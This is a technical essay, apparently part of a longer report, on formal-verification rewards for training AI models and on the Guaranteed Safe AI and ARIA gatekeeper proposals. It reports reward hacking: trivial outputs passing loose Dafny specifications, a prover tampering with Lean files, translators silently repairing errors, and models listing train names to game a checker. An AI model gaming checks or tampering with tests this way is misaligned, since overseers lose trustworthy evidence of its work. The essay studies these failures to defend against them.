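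Losing sound steps pushes the policy towards arguments that are easy to translate. Only 873 of the 30,809 statements that Liu and colleagues obtained were about geometry, and the prover succeeded on 72.3% of these, compared with 82.1% of those in number theory. A policy trained on this signal would probably learn to prefer algebra even where a geometric argument is clearer.

Repairs are more dangerous because they reward mistakes, and GRPO would reinforce a repaired solution as strongly as a real success.

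Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues tested how readily translators do this in *FaithformBench* (2026). They took 12,784 steps from error-free ProcessBench solutions and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it false. Three model judges found that the change had worked in 97.8% of cases. Eight translators then translated both versions into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove or disprove the resulting statements. If the altered step became a provable statement, the translator had repaired it, which the paper terms silent correction. If the original step became a false statement, the translator had introduced a mistake, which the paper terms error induction.

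In one case, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 for a real number x, and the altered version replaced 45 with 51. The Kimina translator made x a natural number. A step of this kind shows why that works:

```
-- faithful and false: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 * 5 = 45
∀ x : ℝ, (3:ℝ)^x = 5 → (3:ℝ)^(x+2) = 51

-- repaired and true: no natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5
∀ x : ℕ, 3^x = 5 → 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Kimina had used real numbers for the correct version of the step, so it evidently knew how to translate it.

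All four translators fine-tuned for Lean often repaired errors. The Goedel translator was the best of the four at keeping correct steps true, but it also repaired the most errors on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues see such repairs as a likely side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean. The four general-purpose models repaired far fewer errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most faithful overall. Every translator's true error rate may be higher, because the test counts no error when the prover can't decide.

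Trainers could plant altered steps like these to test a reward before relying on it, much as GasStationManager proposed planting false theorems. Simple numerical tests can also help. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that numerical checks and checks for contradictory hypotheses caught mistakes that every model judge had missed. Evaluating the cubic at x = 0 exposes the bad factorization, but only if the test uses the factorization from the written proof rather than the one from the repaired Lean version.

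No 2026 paper appears to have used a proof assistant's verdict on ordinary-language steps directly as a reinforcement learning reward. Kim and Yun reward individual steps, but their models write only Lean. *VERICOT* checks ordinary-language steps outside mathematics and code by formalizing each step together with the context that supports it. The method is meant to find errors in the model's reasoning and to make that reasoning more logical. When a theorem already has a trusted formal statement, a trainer can avoid translating the reasoning by rewarding only the Lean proof and treating any accompanying explanation as unchecked.

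## Verified programs: rewarding code that meets its specification

Lean can't check written reasoning until someone translates it, but a program is already in a formal language. To verify it, someone has to add a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. This usually consists of a precondition P, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which describes the required output. A program C is correct if

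∀ x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))

In Lean, C is an ordinary definition and this formula is an ordinary theorem, so the kernel checks its proof like any other. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, automate more of the proving. The programmer writes the precondition and postcondition next to the code, as `requires` and `ensures` clauses. The verifier turns them into proof obligations, such as "this array index is never out of range", and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. The solver often needs hints, mainly loop invariants, facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

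Each of these tools gives the trainer a verdict that covers every permitted input. Dafny's verdict depends on more trusted code than Lean's, because no small kernel rechecks the solver's answer.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a trainer asks for a sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in order. This Lean program meets the specification:

```
def badSort (_xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []   -- ignores its input

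theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=            -- the output is in order
  List.Pairwise.nil                             -- true of any empty list
```

The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, which Lean writes as `Perm`. With that condition added, the trick provably fails:

```
theorem badSort_fails : ¬ ∀ xs : List Nat,
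    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (badSort xs).Perm xs := by
  intro h
  have := (h [3]).2.length_eq    -- equal lengths would mean 0 = 1
  simp [badSort] at this
```

Weaker repairs leave room for other tricks. The table shows which outputs each specification accepts for the input [2, 1, 2]:

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same values | In order, same length and values | In order, rearrangement |
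|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| [1, 2] | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| [1, 1, 2] | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 2, 2] | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A program can produce [1, 1, 2] by removing duplicates, sorting what is left and padding it with copies of the smallest value.

### Training on loose specifications

Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes what happens when many training tasks have specifications like the first one. Tan used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications, sampling eight attempts per problem. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. Attempts that changed the specification or told Dafny to skip a proof earned nothing.

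The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then looked at the five held-out problems whose outputs the training software had logged. One was about packing cowbells, but its specification required only a result of at least 0:

```
ensures result >= 0    // the only condition on the answer
{
  result := 0;         // the model's entire solution
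}
```

Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm. The task file already contained a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. The model satisfied the specification exactly and left it unchanged, unlike LongCat-Flash-Prover, which cheated by tampering with its Lean files. Tan concludes that "the data distribution is part of the reward function."

To get better tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny problems for difficulty, faithfulness to the original task and leaked solutions, and kept 1,149. The average held-out reward on these problems peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The final model may have written almost no programs that verified, because a policy whose programs all compiled but never verified would score 0.1.

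Tan then trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts. Success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t − 1), and changing the specification carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of held-out problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. That 5.4% is a better baseline than the earlier 9.7% used in the thesis's abstract, because the 9.7% and 31.1% figures come from different models and measure different things. The model mostly learned to write better first drafts, since 87 of 90 logged successes on held-out problems came on the first attempt.

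### Credit for each proof obligation

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit for unfinished proofs. Their score starts with Ω, the weighted share of the required proof obligations that the verifier could prove. They add 2 for a complete proof, subtract 1 if the specification changed, and subtract 3 if the program assumes something it should have proved:

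| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

The list of required obligations is fixed before the attempt begins, so the policy can't raise its score by adding easy ones, such as a loop invariant that only asserts `true`.

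On DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, the share of held-out tasks that the model solved with a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Otherwise identical training with a pass/fail reward reached only 71.0%. The 22.5-point lead is far larger than the point or so that Kim and Yun gained by scoring tactics in Lean, probably because the solver can check many obligations separately, so a failed program still contains parts that it has proved. In a Lean proof, by contrast, an early error leaves the value of everything after it unclear.

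Ma and colleagues also trained on bug reports from widely used Python projects, using a small Python model of the required behaviour for each report. The share of held-out models that the policy could implement and verify rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the policy also had to fix the project itself, 72.5% of its patches passed the project's tests, up from 59.6%. The proof covers only the small model, so the tests are the only check on the patch.

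### Proving programs correct in Lean

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split a program's correctness theorem into simpler lemmas. A split earns 0 unless Lean confirms that the lemmas imply the theorem and random testing finds no counterexample to any lemma. If it passes both checks, the reward depends on how much simpler the lemmas are:

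S = max(1 − T · log(Σ exp(dᵢ/T)) / d, 0)

Here d is the number of operators in the theorem, dᵢ is the number in lemma i, and T controls how much the smaller lemmas count. In one example, a theorem with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. If T is 1, the logarithm is 8.31 and the reward is 1 − 8.31/18, or 0.54. A false lemma can still earn this reward if random testing doesn't find a counterexample.

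The system proved 62.0% of 427 theorems from three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning contributed little, raising the success rate on the VERINA benchmark from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32 runs per problem. Most of the performance came from the search and training on examples that larger models had written. Random testing also refuted 47 of the 427 theorems, so in those cases the program did not meet its specification.

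The VERINA benchmark has 189 Lean tasks, each with a description, a program, a specification and tests. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3, with one attempt at each, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but proved only 4.9% of the programs correct. By October 2026, EasyProver, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), had resolved all 189 by proof or refutation. It runs Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training.

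In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduce a benchmark of 161 problems that also tests whether a model can write the specification. The model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. No system they tested completed more than one problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) completed 59 problems with newer models and found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding.

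Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 104 CLEVER problems, but 34 of those proofs were for flawed specifications. In 15 problems, the reference used "and" where it needed "if … then". Suppose a specification is meant to require that m is at least as large as every entry of a list:

```
∀ i, i < xs.length → xs[i]! ≤ m    -- every entry is at most m
∀ i, i < xs.length ∧ xs[i]! ≤ m    -- also claims every i is below the length
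```

No program can meet the version with "and", because i ranges over all natural numbers and a list is finite. Such mistakes also undermine CLEVER's equivalence test, which treats two specifications as equivalent if any program that meets one on all inputs also meets the other. Two specifications that no program can meet therefore pass automatically. Sosso and colleagues found two accepted equivalences of this kind. They suggest comparing specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

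### When the model writes the specification

If a policy writes both the program and its specification, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. As with theorem statements, the safest approach is to have someone else write the specification first. VERINA requires a proof against its own specification even when the model has also written a specification. Ganguly and colleagues have one agent write each theorem and freeze it before another agent tries to prove it.

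Many programs have no specification, and trainers would like models to write one. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. It runs each program on various inputs, then replaces the outputs with wrong ones. A specification that verifies against the program earns more reward the more of these wrong input-output pairs it rejects.

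One example is a program that returns the largest entry of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every entry. The stronger one also requires the result to be one of the entries.

| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | accepts | rejects |
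| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| Share rejected | | 25% | 75% |

Both specifications pass verification, so a pass/fail reward would treat them the same. On one benchmark, the trained 7-billion-parameter model had a verification rate 50% higher, in relative terms, than a model with only supervised training. Its score for rejecting wrong outputs was 26% higher.

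This reward measures how well the specification describes the existing program, so if the program has a bug, a specification that requires the buggy behaviour can receive the full reward. The tests can also miss weaknesses in a specification. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) creates faulty programs with fixed rules and with a language model. In some of its comparisons, about a fifth of the specifications that caught every fault from one method missed a fault from the other. On CLEVER, the random tests in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) flagged 18 specifications, compared with the 80 that Sosso and colleagues found.

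*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that compares code, its specification and a description in ordinary language. In one of its six checks, Dafny verifies that the code meets the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and the system compares the result with the original. For a description like "sorts the list", GPT-4 would presumably write a specification that requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Dafny could not prove this equivalent to a specification that only requires the output to be in order, so Clover would reject the weaker specification.

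Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct examples and none of 240 faulty ones. The faulty examples all passed Dafny's own check because their creators had made sure the code still met the specification. Clover also found six incorrect programs in an existing dataset of 50.

The checks vary in strength. When the only fault was a weak specification, rebuilding the specification from the description caught all 60 cases. Rebuilding the code from the specification caught only 26, and only 16 when the system had ten tries at each check. GPT-4 probably guessed what the programmer wanted and wrote correct code anyway. It also often overlooked missing details when it compared two descriptions.

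As a training reward, Clover would need a description that the policy can't edit. If the policy wrote all three parts, it could make them agree by describing its function as "returns an empty list", specifying that behaviour and returning `[]`.

### Copying Python into Lean

Another problem is that most programs in everyday use are written in languages that Lean cannot reason about directly. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. CPython consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large library. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice its meaning is whatever CPython does.

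For each function, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 writes a line-by-line copy in Lean. It runs the copy and the original function on at least 50,000 tricky inputs, and any disagreement means the copy is wrong. The agent then proves a theorem about the copy. A second agent compares the work with the original function and tries to find flaws.

The copies have to reproduce details that ordinary mathematics ignores. One C function counts the numbers in a Python range. For a positive step, with lo below hi, it computes

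1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

in unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If lo is −2⁶³, hi is 2⁶³ − 1 and step is 1, the computer stores lo as 2⁶³. The bracket becomes (2⁶³ − 2) − 2⁶³ = −2, which wraps around to 2⁶⁴ − 2. Adding 1 gives 2⁶⁴ − 1, the correct count. A copy that used Lean's unlimited integers would give the same answer, but a proof about it would not show that the wrapping is harmless. Andrews and Zhang's copy includes the wrapping, and their theorem proves that the count is always correct.

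By 9 November 2026 the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

At first, Andrews and Zhang asked the agents to prove at least one thing about every function. The agents did, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a later review passed. Many theorems were true but useless, such as "if this function returns a number, the number is at least zero". A function that always crashes satisfies that too, because it never returns a number.

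The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same theorem. In `typeobject.c`, it accepted none of the 142 functions in the first review and 135 by the fifth. In `enum.py`, the number of accepted functions fell from 35 to 29 before reaching 37 of 39. The number can fall because reviewers withdraw an accepted proof, and everything that relies on it, if it turns out to be wrong about real Python. A trainer could automate this check by generating broken versions of each function and rewarding only theorems that the broken versions fail to satisfy.

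The proofs cover every input, but only for the Lean copy. Tests have to show that the copy behaves like Python, and they cover only the inputs someone tried. If the 50,000 inputs were a random sample from ordinary use, complete agreement would give 95% confidence that the copy is wrong on fewer than about one in 17,000 such inputs. Tricky inputs are better at finding bugs, but they don't support an estimate like this.

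Andrews and Zhang therefore also test every accepted statement against real Python. These tests have exposed several valid proofs of statements that are false for real Python. One case involved a 16-terabyte string, where the copy of Python's fast JSON encoder did not account for the computer running out of memory.

A mechanical translator leaves less room for copying mistakes. Ganguly and colleagues had an agent write Rust solutions to 2,356 programming problems, then used Aeneas to translate them into Lean. They still compared the outputs of the two versions, and 2,045 problems passed every stage. The translations include overflow, failed array lookups and other details of real code, which makes proofs harder. EasyProver, which had resolved every VERINA task, proved only 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements about these programs, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. The toolchain handles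 only part of Rust, so it could not replace the agents that copied CPython.

### What a program proof leaves out

In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura repeats that a Lean proof requires trust only in the kernel. Running a verified program requires trust in more than the kernel.

The compiler has to preserve the program's meaning. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 exploited a library function whose compiled code did not match its definition. A program that used this function could have had a valid correctness proof and still given the wrong answer when run. CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, greatly reduces this risk for C programs, but the hardware must still execute the instructions correctly. For example, a proof that `badSort` returns an empty list assumes that no fault changes the computer's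 memory.

Most specifications also don't limit running time. A program that tries every arrangement of a list until it finds one in order meets the full sorting specification. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so a program that checks a billion per second could take 77 years. Lean and Dafny can prove that such a program eventually stops, but that proof gives no useful limit on how long it runs. Trainers can add a time limit to the reward, or require a proof that the program finishes within a stated number of steps.

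Other requirements may never occur to the person writing the specification. Someone who sorts orders by date may expect orders from the same day to stay in their original sequence, but a specification that requires only a sorted rearrangement of the input allows the program to shuffle them. In a language with network access, a specification that describes only the output also allows the program to send the customer list to a stranger.

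## Proposals to use formal rewards outside mathematics and code

A specification can forbid a program from sending out a customer list, because the program itself sends the data. To forbid a program from crashing a car, someone must also describe how the program's output moves the car. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose describing how outputs affect the world for AI systems in general. Dalrymple also launched a programme based on the same idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

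### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, ideally with a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. A simple version of the claim to prove is

∀ x, ∀ w ∈ W, P(x) → S(w(x, C(x)))

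Here x is a situation that the system must handle if P(x) holds, and C(x) is the action it takes. W is the set of ways the world might work, w(x, C(x)) is the outcome if the world works in way w, and S means "safe". The correctness formula for programs has no w because it concerns only the program's output. If people know the odds of different outcomes, the verifier can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

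Suppose a car travels at v metres per second and its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second. It stops after v²/(2b) metres. The world model assumes that b is at least 5, and the specification requires the car to stop before it reaches an obstacle. If the controller brakes when the obstacle is v²/10 metres away, the proof is one line of Lean:

```
theorem stops_in_time (v b : ℝ) (hb : 5 ≤ b) :
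    v^2 / (2 * b) ≤ v^2 / 10 :=    -- stopping distance ≤ distance left
  div_le_div_of_nonneg_left (sq_nonneg v) (by norm_num) (by linarith)
```

At 20 metres per second, the car brakes 40 metres from the obstacle and stops in time. On ice, the braking deceleration b might be 1 metre per second squared, and the car would need 200 metres to stop.

Lean is part of the verifier, where it only checks the finished proof. It can't check whether 5 is the right number for the brakes or whether the camera will detect the obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will find the proofs. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and want one from the top three levels. The lowest of these three is a test that measures how much it has left uncovered, and the highest is a proof that people can read.

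In these proposals, the verifier is mainly a gate that an AI's output must pass before it takes effect. Using its verdict as a training reward would make errors in the world model matter much more, because the policy could increase its reward by exploiting any optimistic mistake. For example, if the model treats ice like a dry road and training rewards the fastest delivery that the verifier approves, the policy has no reason to slow down on ice.

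The paper also sketches how to train the prover with reinforcement learning, together with a model that translates mathematical text into formal statements. A translation would count as correct once the prover had proved it and it had helped to prove other statements, as the original does. Since wrong translations are often easier to prove than right ones, the second condition would have to reject most of the wrong ones.

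### Can anyone model enough of the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. One application in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is an AI that approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only if it can verify that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects on people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state, and Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

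A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the proposal includes much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is far more realistic because checking an order against a list is an ordinary programming task, but the proof covers only the pathogens on the list. Dickson's criticism is fair when applied to the more ambitious guarantees that the paper also proposes.

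Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Someone still has to estimate ε, which requires measurements.

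They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be good at predicting the world, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because the model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read. A guarantee also has to cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker needs only one that works.

Proponents' best defense of world models is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." He would rather people spent the time working out the threats directly. Writing assumptions down does help a regulator, because it makes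 them easier to challenge. It does little for someone training a model, because a policy can earn reward by exploiting a false assumption whether or not anyone wrote it down.

### Harms that nobody can define

The specification may be harder to write than the world model. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on the circumstances of the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may track harm well until a system starts to optimize for it.

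Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system when its parts can't be formally defined. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly, but a rule against hitting anything is much easier to write. They also suggest that AI could propose specifications and find cases where two candidates disagree. Finally, they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no incentive to go further. This last idea helps with open-ended scores, but it doesn't fix a bad specification. For example, the program that answered the cowbell problem with 0 had satisfied its specification completely.

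Even with a good specification, guarantees hold only within the formal model. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

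The proposed safeguard is to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and, if they appear, hand control to a simpler backup system. In the car example, a monitor could notice that b had fallen below 5. But if the car doesn't brake on the ice until it has to stop for the obstacle, the warning comes too late, so the monitor would have to test the brakes gently beforehand.

### ARIA's change of plan

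ARIA's programme began in 2024 and aimed to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The plan had three strands: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to use those tools; and applications in the physical world.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen no team, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work went to the tools instead.

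ARIA then cancelled the second round of projects on software that controls physical equipment and made cybersecurity its main application. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will therefore test physical guarantees less than it planned, but neither reason concerns the mathematics, so the change is not evidence that such guarantees are impossible.

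Projects from the first round continue to their scheduled end. For one on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how supplies move. The whole programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists funding as still open in the cybersecurity track for teams that build and verify security-critical components.

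Formal verification has a better record in cybersecurity than in most fields. In an earlier American programme, verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for equipment such as power grids and water systems. He also expected AI companies to train on tasks like this, because it is hard to get a false proof past a proof assistant's trusted kernel. But a firewall proof covers only the attacks that its specification describes. Ammann recognizes this and expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money pays for tools that help people examine them.

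### Physics, engineering, chemistry, law and hardware

Each of these fields has some reasoning that a machine can check:

| Field | What a checker can prove | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | the answer follows from the stated laws and measurements | the laws apply and the measurements are right |
| Control engineering | the controller keeps the modelled machine stable | the real machine follows the equations |
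| Chemistry | both sides of a reaction have the same atoms | the reaction happens |
| Law and company policy | the decision follows from the rules and the facts | the translated rules and the facts are right |
| Hardware | the circuit design meets its specification | the manufactured chip behaves like the design |

Bodla and Yang ran three provers on two Lean physics benchmarks, LeanPhysBench and PhysLeandata, with 16 attempts per problem. Their tree search solved 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points more of PhysLeandata than plain sampling did. On LeanPhysBench, where the provers could also consult the physics library PhysLib, the gain was 1.5 to 2.0 points. Search without the library did almost as well as plain sampling with it. These gains came from search with fixed models, so they don't show what training on physics rewards would do.

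Such training would face a problem that pure mathematics doesn't have, because measurements are rounded. Newton's second law says that force equals mass times acceleration. A mass of 2.02 kg and an acceleration of 3.02 metres per second squared give a force of 6.1 newtons. If a problem rounds all three to one decimal place, it contradicts itself:

```
example (F m a : ℝ) (law : F = m * a)
    (hF : F = 6.1) (hm : m = 2) (ha : a = 3) : (0 : ℝ) = 1 := by
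  rw [hF, hm, ha] at law    -- the law becomes 6.1 = 2 * 3
  norm_num at law           -- this is false, so anything follows
```

A policy could "solve" this problem whatever the question was. The trainer can prevent this by giving each measurement as a range, such as a mass between 1.95 and 2.05.

Control engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks at every step until the machine settles. Like a Lean proof, it can be hard to find but easy to check. Under Ammann's programme, AI would learn such functions for systems too complicated to analyse by hand, such as a neural network that controls a power grid.

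Suppose an air conditioner measures x, the difference between the room's temperature and the target, and removes half of it every minute. The next difference is x/2, so x² falls to a quarter of its value each minute, and the room approaches the target. If the installed unit is five times as powerful as the model assumes, the next difference is x − 5x/2 = −3x/2, and x² grows by a factor of 2.25 each minute. The room then swings more and more widely between too hot and too cold, even though the proof is correct.

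In chemistry, a program can easily check that the equation for burning methane, CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, has the same atoms on both sides. The reverse equation also balances, but carbon dioxide and water don't turn into methane and oxygen on their own. A reward for balanced equations would be the same for both. Adding measured energy values to the formal model would distinguish them.

Legal and policy rules are closer to logic. Suppose a shop accepts returns of unused goods within 30 days. Given that a customer returned an unused coat after 12 days, a checker can confirm that a refund is due. Whether a coat worn once to a fitting counts as unused depends on the meaning of the word and the facts about the coat. Experts can vet the rules once they are translated into logic, as they do with Amazon's policy tool, but someone must still establish the facts of each case. If the model being trained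 supplied those facts itself, it could earn the reward by always entering "unused".

Hardware suits formal rewards best, because engineers already write chip designs in formal languages. The standard for computer arithmetic fixes the correct result of every division, so the specification of a divider can be complete. Design errors can also be expensive. A faulty divider in the Pentium chip cost Intel $475 million in the 1990s. Engineers commonly prove individual units correct and rely on simulation for the chip as a whole.

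The physical chip can still depart from the design. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next. In the long term, they propose extending the proofs to cover the hardware's physics, starting with simple parts such as sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them.

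### Trains that go east

The gap between a checker and its purpose can also appear in a task that seems entirely formal. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model has to write a general rule that explains the directions. These answers show the difference, with comments after the percent signs:

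```
% a rule: a train goes east if it has a red car
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).

% a list of the trains that go east
eastbound(train0).
eastbound(train3).

% the same list, disguised as a rule (the semicolon means "or")
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1) ; has_car(T,car3_1).
```

The ordinary checker tests whether an answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so it accepts all three. Lean would accept them too if the theorem only required the right directions.

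Helff and colleagues therefore added a second check, which renames every train and car, leaves colours and other properties alone, and runs the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of trains by name fails because `train0` no longer exists.

They used 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. The table shows the 250 hardest. The last column adds the lists to the real rules, which gives the score that the ordinary checker would report:

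| Model | Found a rule | Lists | Score with the ordinary checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 2% |

On these puzzles, the ordinary checker would rank GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, well above GPT-5. With more thinking, GPT-5 mini also produced more lists and more rules.

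Only models that had apparently trained on automatically checked rewards wrote lists. This comparison is suggestive at best. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models, so the team had to presume which ones had such training. GPT-5 nano alone also wrote 368 of the 500 lists. Two Olmo 3 models that did train on checked rewards wrote none, though Olmo 3.1, which trained for longer, wrote 13.

The training experiment is much better evidence. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that one earned its reward from the ordinary checker and the other from the check with new names. In the run with the ordinary checker, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10.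 In the other run, the gap stayed close to zero. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind and one type of puzzle, but the difference in the checker is the obvious cause.

The new check also has a loophole. A model could identify each eastbound train by its properties and join the descriptions with "or", as in "has a short red car and a long blue one, or has three green cars". Renaming doesn't affect properties, so this answer would pass, although it is still a list. Testing each rule on trains the model hasn't seen would catch many such answers.

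### Three questions for any field

Before using a formal reward, a trainer can ask whether the goal can be written down completely. This is possible for a divider. In the train puzzles, the goal was a general rule, but the ordinary checker tested only the trains' directions. The trainer can look for gaps by finding the lowest-effort output that would pass, such as a list of trains instead of a rule, or a methane reaction that runs backwards. If that output is useless, the written goal is incomplete.

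Someone also needs to check that the formal terms match the world. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the match between the verified model and the finished system as part of the quality of formal evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) also lists that match among the things a proof depends on. Ammann describes a regulator who receives a proof from a company and needs a reason to believe it is about this system and not another. Checking once before training isn't enough, because training favours actions that exploit errors in the formal model. The trainer should measure real outcomes again on the actions the trained policy prefers.

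Finally, applications differ in who bears the consequences of the remaining errors. Intel paid for replacements when its divider was wrong, so it had a strong reason to find such errors earlier. If an AI approves a dangerous DNA sequence because the sequence was missing from a list, the public bears most of the harm. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids the sale of drugs without them. The comparison is a good one, but the bounds for drugs come from trials on people, so a similar law for AI would need evidence about the world as well as proofs.

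| Task | Is the written goal complete? | Who checks the link to the world? | Who bears the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divider in a chip | yes | the manufacturer, by testing chips | the manufacturer and its customers |
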